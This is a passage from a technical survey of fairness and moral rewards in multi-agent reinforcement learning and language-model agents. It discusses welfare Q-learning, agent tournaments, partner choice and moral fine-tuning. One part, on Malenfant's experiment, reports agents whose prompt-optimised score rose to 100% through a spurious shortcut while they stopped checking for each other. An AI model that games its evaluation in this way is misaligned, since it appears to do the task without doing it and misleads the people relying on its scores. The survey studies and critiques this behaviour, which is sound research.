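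$$\mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} W\big(\mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a')\big)$$

where bold symbols are lists with one entry per user, s' is the next state and W is the generalised Gini function. The returns have to stay separate because the fairness score of today's payoffs and the score of future payoffs do not add up to the score of the total. The method has a flaw, which Siddique and colleagues acknowledge: it chooses the best action separately for each possible next state, and so maximises an average of fairness scores instead of the fairness of average returns.

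Their policy-gradient versions maximise expected fairness directly. They compute the usual update for each user and give the largest weight to the user with the lowest expected return. In the experiments, each weight was half the previous one, so with two users the worse-off one counted twice as much. The fair algorithms had higher Gini welfare scores than the standard ones in all three test environments: traffic control, a computer network with 16 hosts, and a conservation problem involving sea otters and the abalones they eat. Their average performance was somewhat lower. In the conservation problem, for example, the standard algorithms achieved a higher total density of the two species but much less balanced populations.

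Zimmer and colleagues extended this approach to several agents that each see only part of the environment. Agents share estimates of their users' returns and of how much better or worse than expected their latest actions turned out. Each agent has a self-oriented policy, which maximises the returns of that agent's own users, and a team-oriented policy, which maximises welfare and takes the self-oriented policy's recommendations as input. Agents use only the self-oriented policy at the start of training, then use the team-oriented policy more and more often, and use it exclusively in the second half.

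They tested this in a game where ten agents collect resources and those that collect more become bigger and faster, so early inequality grows. Agents with both policies collected more resources in total and shared them more equally than agents trained directly on welfare. The method may suit social dilemmas less well. Zimmer and colleagues proved that it gets close to the best possible welfare, but how close depends partly on the error from ignoring agents' effects on each other, and those effects are what create a social dilemma.

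### Adding past payoffs to the state

For episode fairness, Fan and colleagues combine separate values with a record of past payoffs. After c steps, their Welfare Q-Learning algorithm chooses

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} W\big(\mathbf{r}_{acc} + \gamma^{c}\,\mathbf{Q}(s,a')\big)$$

where r_acc is what each user has received so far, with later payoffs discounted. In a simulated taxi service with several routes, this achieved higher Nash welfare than using the same learned values without the record. It also beat the best fixed weighting of the routes, which produced the most trips but neglected some routes. Learning took longer with more routes.

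Fan and colleagues proved that the learned values converge, but not that the resulting policy is optimal. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a policy arbitrarily close to the best one, even if the environment involves no chance. The proof turns dividing indivisible items into a game in which each state is an item and each action gives it to one user. Computer scientists already knew that the maximum Nash welfare in such divisions is hard to approximate. An efficient method does exist for expected fairness in small environments.

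Adding a record to the state also gives the agent more situations to learn about. Alamdari and colleagues reduce the experience needed with an algorithm called FairQCM, which works out after each real step what would have followed from the same action if the record had been different. In their test, a server gives one doughnut per step to one of five customers, who are not always at the counter. If the server gives a doughnut to the third customer, the algorithm can also learn how good that choice would have been if this customer had already received ten. FairQCM achieved higher Nash welfare than the other learning methods they tested and also did best in a simulation of lending to two groups.

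This shortcut assumes that the record does not affect what happens next in the environment. In a social dilemma, other agents may treat an agent differently once it has taken a lot, which would make the imagined steps wrong.

Another problem is that totals keep growing in long episodes. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, use totals in which older payoffs count less, like Hughes and colleagues' traces. If payoffs are at most 1 and the decay factor is 0.99, such a total never exceeds 100, whereas an ordinary total can reach 10,000 after 10,000 steps.

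Their reward at each step is mostly the change in welfare since the previous step. With ordinary totals, these changes add up to the welfare at the end of the episode. In two rounds of the running example, with the minimum as the welfare function, taking turns earns 1 and then 4, while mutual defection earns 2 and then 2. The reward therefore favours taking turns, by 5 to 4 in total, but this advantage appears only at the second step.

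Kumar and Yeoh trained a controller to divide two resources per step among ten agents, two of which consistently valued the resources highly. With undiscounted totals, the controller learned to be fair in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it did no better than a controller without memory. With discounted totals, it still learned to be fair at 10,000 steps. A discount factor of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, but the minimum across agents required 0.99. The minimum changes only when the worst-off agent gains, so it provides feedback less often.

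The 2026 experiments by Siddique and colleagues also support remembering past payoffs. They compared versions of one algorithm in the conservation problem, in a resource-gathering game and in an online shop that advertises seven products. Adding past payoffs to the state improved fairness, and also allowing random choices generally improved it further, though the experiments used only five random seeds.

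How long an agent should remember is partly a moral question. Suppose Alice receives resources alone for ten steps before Bob joins. A controller that remembers everything and maximises the minimum then gives Bob everything until he catches up, which Kumar and Yeoh think could be unfair to Alice. But they consider a full record especially relevant in areas such as healthcare and education funding, where past disparities matter. Forgetting also benefits exploiters. With a factor of 0.9, the 3-point lead from exploiting someone once in the running example shrinks to about 1 point after ten rounds, even if the exploiter does nothing to make up for it.

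## What happens when agents with different objectives meet

In most of the experiments described so far, all agents in a group learned from the same kind of reward. A designer who controls only some of the agents can't ensure this, so an agent trained to benefit the group may meet selfish agents or agents trained on a different definition of fairness.

### A tournament with six types of agent

In their 2023 tournament, Tennant and colleagues had six types of agent play against each other and against copies of themselves. Four of them have appeared before: the selfish agent, the utilitarian agent, the equality agent and the mixed agent, which gives equality and kindness equal weight. The other two learned from rules about moves and ignored payoffs:

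- The kindness agent gets 5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting.
- The deontological agent gets −5 for defecting on an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. The name refers to duty-based ethics, which judges an act by whether it breaks a norm.

These agents don't need to know what the other agent earned.

Each pair played 10,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Volunteer's Dilemma or the Stag Hunt, using the Q-learning method described earlier. Tennant and colleagues ran each pairing 100 times and recorded what the agents did at the end. The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents behaved almost identically, so the table groups them as "cooperative":

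| Pair | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperative agents | 100% mutual cooperation | 100% mutual cooperation | 100% mutual cooperation |
| Selfish and cooperative | 100% exploitation | 56–57% exploitation, over 40% mutual cooperation | Up to 43% exploitation, over 55% mutual cooperation |
| Two selfish agents | 100% mutual defection | 21% mutual cooperation | 36% mutual defection |
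| Selfish and equality | 100% mutual defection | 34% mutual cooperation | 45% mutual cooperation, 42% mutual defection |
| Two equality agents | 50% mutual defection | 40% mutual defection | 48% mutual defection |
| Equality and cooperative | 15–20% exploitation | 56–57% exploitation | 13% exploitation, 83% mutual cooperation |

The cooperative agents never exploited anyone in any game, so in every case of exploitation involving them, they were the losers.

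In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish agents earned 4 per round against cooperative agents, which earned 1. The percentages imply that, by the end of training, a selfish agent averaged about 3.3 per round across all six types of opponent and a utilitarian agent about 2.6. The selfish agent did well because four of the six types cooperated with it unconditionally.

Selfish agents have the same advantage in any mix of the two types. Suppose that a share f of a population is selfish, the rest is utilitarian, and agents meet at random. A selfish agent then earns 4 − 2f per round on average and a utilitarian agent 3 − 2f. The selfish agent is ahead by 1, although everyone would earn 3 in a purely utilitarian population and only 2 in a purely selfish one. If designers copied whichever agents earned the most, utilitarian agents would gradually disappear.

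Whether the deontological agent keeps cooperating with a defector depends on how the program breaks ties. After the opponent has defected, the agent's reward is 0 whatever it does. Cooperating never brings a penalty, so the best future value is also 0, and the Q-learning update leaves the values of both actions in these states at exactly 0. With random tie-breaking, the agent would defect against a selfish opponent about half the time.

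### Results that look like unfinished learning

The selfish agents seem to have become nicer in the other two games, where they often cooperated with cooperative partners. They had no selfish reason to do so in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where defecting on a steady cooperator earns 5 and cooperating earns 4. In the Stag Hunt, defecting on a cooperator earns 4 instead of 5, yet the agents did so in up to 43% of runs. The partners never retaliated, so effects on future rounds can't explain either choice.

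The likely reason is that, in both games, a selfish agent earns 3 on average from either action when its opponent plays randomly, cooperating half the time. The agent may start to favour one action by chance, and as it explores less, it has fewer chances to discover that the other has become better. In both games, the selfish agents chose the best response to a cooperator in a little more than half of the runs, which fits this explanation. With longer training, they would probably exploit cooperators more often in the Volunteer's Dilemma and less often in the Stag Hunt.

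Exploitation does less damage in the Volunteer's Dilemma than in the other two games, because the exploited agent still gets more than it would from mutual defection.

It is harder to explain why equality agents exploited cooperative ones so often in this game. Their reward is 1 for cooperating with a cooperator and 0.57 for exploiting one, so their incentive to cooperate is only somewhat weaker than in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

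### Why the equality reward produced less equality

Tennant and colleagues found that the equality agent achieved less equality than the other moral agents in all three games, even though it learns to maximise the same measure of equality they used to compare the agents. They attribute this to unfinished learning. In longer runs, described in an appendix, the agent slowly converged to full cooperation, as the other moral agents had.

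This explains why the equality agent exploited cooperative partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each exploitative round scores 0.4 instead of 1, so exploitation in 15% to 20% of runs lowers the average score to about 0.9.

An equality agent is indifferent between mutual cooperation and mutual defection because both outcomes are equal. This indifference can't directly lower its score, so two equality agents may keep defecting on each other however long they train. But the reward also gives the agent no guidance while its partner moves at random, which slows its learning and contributes to the exploitation.

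The ranking also depends on the opponent. Against a selfish agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equality agent defects and scores 1 for equality, while a utilitarian agent cooperates, is exploited and scores 0.4. If two equality agents always end up making the same move, the equality agent averages about 0.93 in the final rounds across all six opponents, and the utilitarian agent averages 0.88. The equality reward produced less equality with cooperative partners but more with selfish ones.

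### Populations that choose their partners

Agents paired for 10,000 rounds cannot leave a bad partner. In their 2024 study, Tennant and colleagues instead let agents choose their partners. They built on earlier work in which purely selfish agents learned to cooperate once they had this choice, because selfish agents prefer to play with cooperators and a cooperative reputation therefore attracts partners.

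The new study had nine types of agent. Besides the selfish, utilitarian, deontological, equality and kindness agents, it included four antisocial types with roughly opposite rewards:

- The anti-utilitarian agent minimises the total payoff.
- The malicious deontological agent gets 5 for defecting on somebody who cooperated in their previous game.
- The inequality agent maximises the payoff difference divided by the payoff sum.
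- The aggression agent gets 5 for defecting on anyone.

Each population had 16 agents: eight of a majority type and one of each of the eight other types. In every episode, each agent saw everybody's latest move, chose a partner and played one round of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. When deciding whether to cooperate, it saw only its partner's latest move. Each agent used two small neural networks, one for choosing partners and one for playing. Training lasted 30,000 episodes, with 20 runs per population.

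Cooperation was highest in populations with a utilitarian or kindness majority, where about 70% of agents cooperated by the end. In those populations, 11 of the 16 agents (69%) were prosocial, so the high rate can be explained almost entirely by prosocial agents acting on their own rewards, without the other agents having become more cooperative.

With a deontological majority, the population had the same share of prosocial agents but reached only 60% cooperation, mainly because of whom its members chose to play with. Cooperation was lower still with an equality majority and lowest with an anti-utilitarian majority.

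Kindness agents defected increasingly often for a period before they settled on cooperation. Tennant and colleagues suggest that defecting made agents more likely to be selected at that stage. But a kindness agent gets a reward of 5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, whoever its partner is, so instability in the neural networks may have been a larger cause.

### Who made selfish agents cooperate

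Selfish agents mostly defected in all but two of the nine populations. When most agents were utilitarian, selfish agents cooperated more at first, but their cooperation rate fell to 10% in the second half of training. Only an equality majority had a lasting effect, and selfish agents in that population cooperated nearly 40% of the time.

Tennant and colleagues explain this by noting that the equality agents themselves cooperated about 40% of the time. That can't be the whole explanation, because defecting earns a selfish agent 1 more whatever its partner does, so a partner who cooperates at a fixed rate gives it no reason to cooperate.

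A likelier reason is that equality agents respond to reputation. Their reward is highest when they make the same move as their partner, and their only clue to that move is the partner's previous one. An equality agent that relies on this clue plays something like tit for tat. A selfish agent that has just cooperated would then be more likely to meet cooperation in its next game. Its partner's cooperation would add 3 to its payoff, more than the 1 it gave up by cooperating. A utilitarian agent cooperates regardless of reputation, so it offers no such incentive.

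The study didn't test this conjecture. The selfish agent also didn't observe its own last move when playing, so its learning algorithm could not easily connect a partner's cooperation with the agent's earlier behaviour. That may be why it cooperated less than half the time.

The equality majority also produced the most equal payoffs, unlike the equality agents in the 2023 tournament, but the average equality score never exceeded 0.7. A game scores 1 when both players make the same move and 0 when one exploits the other, which gives payoffs of 4 and 0, so at least 30% of games ended in exploitation. Random moves would have averaged 0.5. Mutual defection produced equal payoffs about as often as mutual cooperation did.

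Equality was also fairly high with utilitarian and kindness majorities, because of mutual cooperation, and with anti-utilitarian and aggression majorities, because of mutual defection. The worse-off player's payoff averaged around 1.5 with utilitarian and kindness majorities and was also relatively high with an equality majority. It was only between 0.5 and 1 in the other populations, including those with anti-utilitarian and aggression majorities.

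### Agents that seek out their exploiters

The deontological agents had the lowest game payoffs of any type. They learned to cooperate almost always and then chose partners who defected on them, especially anti-utilitarian and aggression agents. Those two types earned particularly high game payoffs in populations with a deontological majority.

Tennant and colleagues trace this to the wording of the norm. A deontological agent is penalized only for defecting against a partner who cooperated last time, so the safest partner is a known defector. The incentive is tiny once the agent has learned to cooperate. Agents in the study moved at random 5% of the time, and half of those moves were defections. With a penalty of 5 for each violation, the average penalty is 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 per game with a cooperative partner and zero with a defector. To avoid this penalty, the agent accepts a game payoff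 of 0 instead of 3.

Partner choice did not isolate selfish agents either. In populations with a selfish majority, most other types chose selfish partners about as often as they chose anyone else. Only the malicious deontological and aggression agents avoided them, and the malicious deontological agent did so to find cooperators to exploit.

The reward formulas explain why most moral agents did not avoid defectors. The next table shows what each type earns per game if it makes its best move against a partner who always cooperates or always defects, ignoring random moves:

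| Agent | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 4 | 1 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 4 |
| Equality | 1 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 |
| Deontological | 0 | 0 |

Of the four prosocial types, only the utilitarian agent has a reason to prefer cooperative partners. The selfish agent prefers them even more strongly relative to its payoffs, because it can exploit them.

### Learning from partners with mixed orientations

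The games in these studies have only two moves. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) examined mixed populations in larger environments to find out what a selfish newcomer learns from partners who differ in how much they care about others.

Three of their four environments are grid-world versions of matrix games: the Stag Hunt, the Volunteer's Dilemma (which they call Chicken) and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players collect green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player hits the other with a beam, both receive rewards as if each had cooperated with a probability equal to the green share of the resources it had collected.

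In the first experiment, four agents with Social Value Orientation angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° trained together. Their reward was the linear version, so these angles correspond to altruism weights of about −0.27, 0, 1.7 and 3.7. Groups of four selfish agents were also trained for comparison.

The selfish agents behaved much alike, while the others collected a larger share of green resources the higher their angle. This fits the thresholds for altruism. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0, so cooperating earns the higher reward when w is above 2/3 against a cooperator and above 1/4 against a defector. Two of the four agents are below both thresholds and two are above both, so each agent's best action is the same whatever its partner does.

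Madhushani and colleagues then froze these agents and trained a new selfish agent against them. What it learned depended on the game:

- In the Stag Hunt, it learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. A newcomer trained with selfish agents always defected.
- In the Volunteer's Dilemma, it tended to cooperate with defectors and defect on cooperators.
- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it always defected.

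A newcomer exposed to altruists became more cooperative only in the Stag Hunt, where cooperating with a cooperator is in its own interest. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, it learned to recognise cooperators and exploit them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection was the best response to every partner it had met.

The last step was to test the newcomers with unfamiliar partners, some of whom played tit for tat or stopped cooperating after a defection. In each scenario, the best result among the agents tested scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The scores below are averages over all scenarios. The fourth environment, Externality Mushrooms, has five players.

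| Environment | Newcomer trained with mixed orientations | Newcomer trained with selfish agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 |

Madhushani and colleagues conclude that diverse partners improve performance with strangers in some situations, but these scores are weak evidence for that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two newcomers' scores differed by 0.039 even though both always defected. The advantage in the Stag Hunt is only half that difference and may be noise, especially since each score averages only three training runs. The change in how the Stag Hunt newcomer behaved is better evidence than its score.

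Newer work in large environments has not settled how moral agents fare with selfish ones. When Wei and colleagues compared rewards in Cleanup, for example, they gave both agents in each pair the same objective, so the comparison doesn't show how their agents would do with selfish partners.

### Mixing selfish and moral rewards

Tennant and colleagues suggest that rewards combining selfish and moral terms might make agents more robust, but whether they do depends on the reward formula and the game.

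An altruism weight is already such a mixture, but it can't protect an agent in the running example, where the threshold for cooperating is the same against cooperators and defectors. It can help in games where the threshold against a defector is higher. If T, R, P and S are 5, 4, 3 and 1, the thresholds are 1/3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. An agent with w = 1/2 cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors.

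In Madhushani and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, the order is reversed. Against a cooperator, an agent with w = 1/2 earns a moral reward of 5 for defecting and 4.5 for cooperating. Against a defector, it earns 1.5 for defecting and 2.5 for cooperating. It therefore defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors, which is the opposite of what a designer would want.

Inequity aversion, another mixture, works better in the running example, because an agent with enough guilt does best by matching the other's move. A selfish opponent then gets 2 per round instead of the 4 it would get against a utilitarian agent. But two inequity-averse agents may defect on each other. A designer who wants cooperation to be the agent's best move against everyone has to accept that selfish opponents can exploit it, at least as long as the agent's choice doesn't depend on earlier rounds.

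### Conditional cooperation

An agent that remembers earlier rounds can cooperate only with those who have cooperated, which changes what a selfish opponent should do. Against tit for tat in the running example, with a discount factor of 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Steady defection is worth 4 in the first round and 18 afterwards, or 22 in total, and alternating between the two moves is worth about 26. Q-learning can find the best response to a fixed strategy like this if it explores enough.

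The deontological reward penalizes defecting on a cooperator but not cooperating with a defector. Tennant and colleagues note that the effects of a norm of punishing defectors are not yet known. Even a small penalty for cooperating with somebody who has just defected would break the tie between the two actions in the agent's table. The agent would then play tit for tat and stop a selfish opponent from exploiting it repeatedly.

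Strict retaliation lowers payoffs when agents make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns exploiting each other until another mistake occurs. With rare random errors, they spend half their time alternating this way, a quarter in mutual cooperation and a quarter in mutual defection. Each averages 2.5 per round, the same as if both moved at random and 0.5 less than each of two utilitarian agents would. Forgiving some defections fixes this but again lets selfish opponents exploit the agent to some extent.

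Retaliation also conflicts with the utilitarian reward in the short run, because defecting against a defector lowers that round's total from 5 to 4. It increases the total over time only if the opponent responds by cooperating, which raises the total to 6. A utilitarian agent could in principle learn to retaliate for this reason, but it would have to continue long enough for the other agent's behaviour to change, and its own reward would be lower until then.

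In a grid world, an agent must also recognise when another agent is defecting. An agent that isn't cleaning the river may be exploiting the group, or it may have just finished cleaning where the observer couldn't see it.

### Choosing or paying partners

Before the population study, Tennant and colleagues expected partner choice to largely lead to cooperation among utilitarian agents, because they earn more with cooperative partners. The 2024 results are compatible with this but show that partner choice alone is not enough, because a moral reward can leave an agent indifferent to its partner's behaviour or even favour defectors. A designer could train the partner-choosing network on game payoffs and the playing network on the moral reward. A deontological agent would then have a reason to seek cooperators, but it would also stop helping agents with a bad record, including those that defected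 only by mistake or in retaliation.

Partner choice also requires visible and reliable reputations. If agents judge each other only by the latest move, a defector can restore its reputation by cooperating once. Agents also can't avoid a free-rider by choosing another partner when everyone shares one river or fishery.

Agents can also learn to reward each other for cooperating. Wei and colleagues mention one such method, which led to a nearly optimal division of labour in social dilemmas. In the running example, a selfish agent facing a cooperator would need an incentive of more than 1 to cooperate, and its partner would gain 2 if it did. If the partner transfers 1.5, the selfish agent ends up with 4.5 and the partner with 1.5. Both do better than under exploitation, when they get 4 and 1, but the selfish agent still receives three times as much as the partner, which would have cooperated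 without an incentive.

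## Training language-model agents on moral rewards

Most of the agents described so far knew nothing about their game when training began. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, and most chatbots have also had reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The model brings habits from this training to a social dilemma. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated too much and responded little to changes in payoffs. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) suggests that this happens because the reward in RLHF is a training signal, not a payoff inside the game, so it makes a model cooperative as an assistant without teaching it what it gains or loses by its moves.

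A moral reward replaces human ratings with a formula. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) argue in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* that ratings are expensive, may come from unrepresentative people and leave the underlying values implicit, whereas anyone can read a reward function. However, the formula requires an environment with defined moves and payoffs, while people can rate answers on any subject.

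### A Prisoner's Dilemma as a text prompt

Tennant and colleagues used Gemma2-2b-it, an open model with about two billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal device. Its prompt describes a game against "another agent A", gives the payoff matrix as a table and lists both players' previous moves. The model must make its move by answering "action1" (cooperate) or "action2" (defect). The prompt doesn't mention cooperation, defection or the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the model might otherwise repeat text about them from its training data. T, R, P and S are 4, 3, 1 and 0, slightly different from the values in the running example.

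Any other answer earned −6. For a valid answer, the model received one of four rewards:

- Selfish: its own payoff.
- Utilitarian: the sum of both payoffs.
- Norm-based: −3 for defecting on an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- Combined: its own payoff plus the norm-based penalty.

Tennant and colleagues trained the model with PPO for 1,000 episodes. Each episode had five rounds against tit for tat or three against another learning model, for a total of at most 5,000 rounds, half as many as the Q-learners played in the 2023 tournament. A further penalty kept the model's word probabilities close to their original values so that it wouldn't lose its ability to use language. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

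The model was prompted to choose the action with the highest score in points, whichever reward it was trained on. With the utilitarian and norm-based rewards, it therefore had to learn to act against a literal reading of its instructions.

### What the models learned

The next table shows how much more reward the model gets in the current round for cooperating than for defecting. This difference doesn't depend on the opponent's move in that round, but it can depend on the opponent's previous move.

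| Reward | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected | Learned behaviour against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −1 | −1 | Defects |
| Utilitarian | +2 | +2 | Cooperates |
| Norm-based | +3 | 0 | Almost never defects on a cooperator and mostly cooperates |
| Combined | +2 | −1 | Cooperates about half the time but avoids defecting on a cooperator |

The combined reward favours playing tit for tat, because the norm favours neither move after the opponent defects, and the model's own payoff then favours defecting. If two tit-for-tat players start from random previous moves, as they did in each episode, they cooperate half the time on average. This is consistent with the result in the last row.

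The selfish model did not do well even in terms of its own payoff. Against tit for tat, steady defection earns 1 per round after the first, while steady cooperation earns 3. The algorithm probably linked each answer only to the payoff from the same round, so the model could not learn that defecting would lower its later payoffs.

When two models learned at the same time, the results were similar, though the utilitarian and combined rewards led to slightly more defection.

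Tennant and colleagues also tested whether a moral reward could correct a selfish model. They trained models on the selfish reward for 500 episodes and then on the utilitarian or norm-based reward for another 500. The models cooperated more after the switch, but less than models trained on a moral reward for all 1,000 episodes. In later tests, however, both groups behaved similarly. Selfish behavior learned over only 500 episodes may be easier to change than behavior learned over longer training.

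### Testing the models in other games

Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models in four other games, with new action words ("action3" and "action4") and an opponent that moved at random. They measured regret, the difference between the highest moral reward available in a game and the reward the model received.

Two of these games were the Stag Hunt and the Volunteer's Dilemma. In Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to go to the same concert but prefer different ones. In Defective Coordination, both players get 4 if they both defect, 1 if they both cooperate and 0 otherwise. The last two columns below give the expected utilitarian regret of two simple strategies, as a percentage of the highest possible total:

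| Game | Total if both cooperate | Total if one defects | Total if both defect | Regret, always cooperate | Regret, always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 17% | 50% |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 31% | 69% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4 | 5 | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 88% | 50% |

The utilitarian model had lower regret than the other models in most games. It did worse in the three coordination games (Stag Hunt, Bach or Stravinsky and Defective Coordination) than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and especially badly in Defective Coordination. Always cooperating would produce the same pattern, and the model cooperated almost every time.

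Most of these games don't test whether the model had learned to maximise the total. Against a random opponent, no strategy produces a higher total than always cooperating in the first four games, so the higher regret in the Stag Hunt and in Bach or Stravinsky comes from the opponent's random moves. Defective Coordination is the only game where maximising the total requires a different strategy.

### A habit instead of an objective

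In Defective Coordination, the utilitarian model kept cooperating, although defecting would have produced an average total of 4 instead of 1. Defecting would also have earned the model itself more points on average, so even a model that only followed the prompt should have defected. The utilitarian model had learned to cooperate rather than to pursue the objective that made cooperation worthwhile in training.

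The model's training gave it no reason to learn anything beyond always cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always adds 2 to the players' total payoff, so a model that always cooperates receives the same rewards as one that calculates totals. Tennant and colleagues suggest this explanation, and add that the model may be unable to take the opponent's previous move into account.

The norm-based model transferred better. It almost never defected on a cooperator in any of the games, although it mostly defected after a defection. Its norm refers only to moves, so following it requires the same behaviour whatever the payoffs. The utilitarian model violated the norm just as rarely, because an agent that always cooperates can't violate it.

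Further tests showed that the behaviour depended closely on words and their order. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the selfish model appeared highly moral and the moral models appeared worse, because they all kept choosing the words they had learned. The new words avoid this problem, but the lower number still means cooperation. Reversing only the rows or only the columns of the payoff table made little difference, but reversing both made selfish models appear more cooperative than moral ones. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore come from an option's position or number.

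The models acted much as before when a new prompt described the payoffs in sentences. When the prompt instead described flatmates deciding whether to clean, without any payoffs, the models' choices were closer to random but still favored the behavior they had been trained toward.

More capable models can also learn a shortcut. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game in which each agent must avoid a hidden unsafe option that only another agent can reveal, at a loss to itself. An optimiser rewrote the prompt of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to raise the group's average score, without changing the model's weights. The group's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the rate at which agents checked for each other fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. Instead, they avoided the option with the highest visible value, which was always the unsafe one. With the same prompt, success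 fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed that pattern and to 0% when he reversed it.

Malenfant made such a shortcut useless by optimising prompts on pairs of cases that look the same but have different unsafe options. A designer could likewise train a utilitarian model on several games that differ in which move gives the highest total payoff, and shuffle the words and their order.

The results for Gemma2-2b-it are best seen as an early demonstration that a moral reward can change how a language model plays. They don't show that newer models would fail to follow the objective across games. In another of Malenfant's experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when helping would slightly lower its own payoff, and always helped when helping would slightly raise it. A model can also cooperate against its own interest without misreading the payoffs. Claude Fable 5 answered every question about the payoffs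 correctly, but still helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping lowered its own payoff.

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) later applied norm-based training to larger models, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, rewarding them with their own payoffs plus a moral reward. As a side effect, the largest model's score on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, fell by about 11 percentage points.

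### Imitating calculated choices

Lu and colleagues put the moral objective into training examples instead of a reward. They defined utility functions for two agents: *homo economicus*, which maximises its own payoff, and *homo moralis*, which also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does. They then calculated each agent's best strategies in classic economic games and fine-tuned GPT-4o to reproduce those strategies and the reasoning behind them.

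In the standard version by the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, *homo moralis* maximises

$$(1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y)+\kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

Here π(x, y) is the agent's own payoff when it plays x and the other plays y, and κ is the weight on the imagined case in which both play x. In the running example, defecting against a cooperator gives a reward of 4 − 2κ, and cooperating gives 3. Against a defector, defecting gives 2 and cooperating gives 1 + 2κ. Cooperating therefore gives the higher reward in both cases if κ is above 1/2. Unlike the utilitarian and altruistic rewards, this function doesn't use the other agent's payoff.

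With a payoff-based reward, a model tries actions and learns from the resulting payoffs. Here, the designer calculates the best action in advance and trains the model to imitate it. This avoids the problems of exploration and changing opponents, and the training examples can include different payoffs that change which action is best. But the model gets no feedback on its own play, and the method only works if the designer can calculate the best action.

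The fine-tuned models behaved more consistently than GPT-4o in the economic games, and the training also affected their decisions outside the games. When asked about self-driving cars, both fine-tuned models approved of saving the larger number of people. The *homo economicus* model became less willing to buy a car that would do this if it might sacrifice family members, but the *homo moralis* model did not.

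Lu and colleagues also had the models set prices for two competing sellers. When the prompt encouraged collusion, GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price and the *homo moralis* model charged the least of the three models. When the prompt stressed competition, the *homo economicus* model charged the competitive equilibrium price and the *homo moralis* model charged well below it. These low prices are hard to derive from the *homo moralis* utility function. Both sellers would earn more if both charged the monopoly price, so a seller that imagines its rival charging the same price as it does should favour high prices. The model may have learned a broader idea of morality that includes the customers.

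### Rewarding moral reasoning

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a language model to reason and decide according to a named ethical theory in dilemmas described in ordinary language. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, had labelled the choice that each theory supports. In one dilemma, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Claude labelled killing as the utilitarian choice and refusing as the choice of both duty-based and virtue ethics.

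An and Du trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, separately on each theory. They used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An answer scored 3 points for the labelled choice, −1 for the other choice and −3 if the decision was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each keyword associated with the theory, up to 2 points. Keywords could not make up for the wrong choice, which scored 4 points less than the right one.

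There were 119 dilemmas for training and 50 for testing, all of them cases on which the theories disagree. The scores on the test dilemmas were:

| Theory | Before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Duty-based | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

An and Du calculate the utilitarian score by measuring how often the model's choices match each of three theories, then applying a softmax function so that the results add up to 1. A score of 0.964 therefore doesn't mean that the model made the utilitarian choice 96.4% of the time. Lowering the softmax's temperature parameter exaggerates the differences between the match rates. At a temperature of 1, even a perfect utilitarian model could score no more than 0.58, so An and Du must have used a lower temperature. At 0.1, for example, a utilitarian match rate about 40 percentage points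 above the other two would be enough for 0.964.

Using the best score on the test dilemmas also overstates the performance of the duty-based model, which peaked halfway through training and then got worse. This matters less for the utilitarian model's score, because that model peaked at the last step.

An and Du's reward for the utilitarian model measures agreement with another model's labels for what utilitarianism requires, not payoffs. Any mistakes in the labels therefore become part of the objective. The reward can be used for dilemmas that cannot be written as a payoff matrix. It also depends on the words in the explanation, which a payoff-based reward does not.

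### Training larger models on the total payoff

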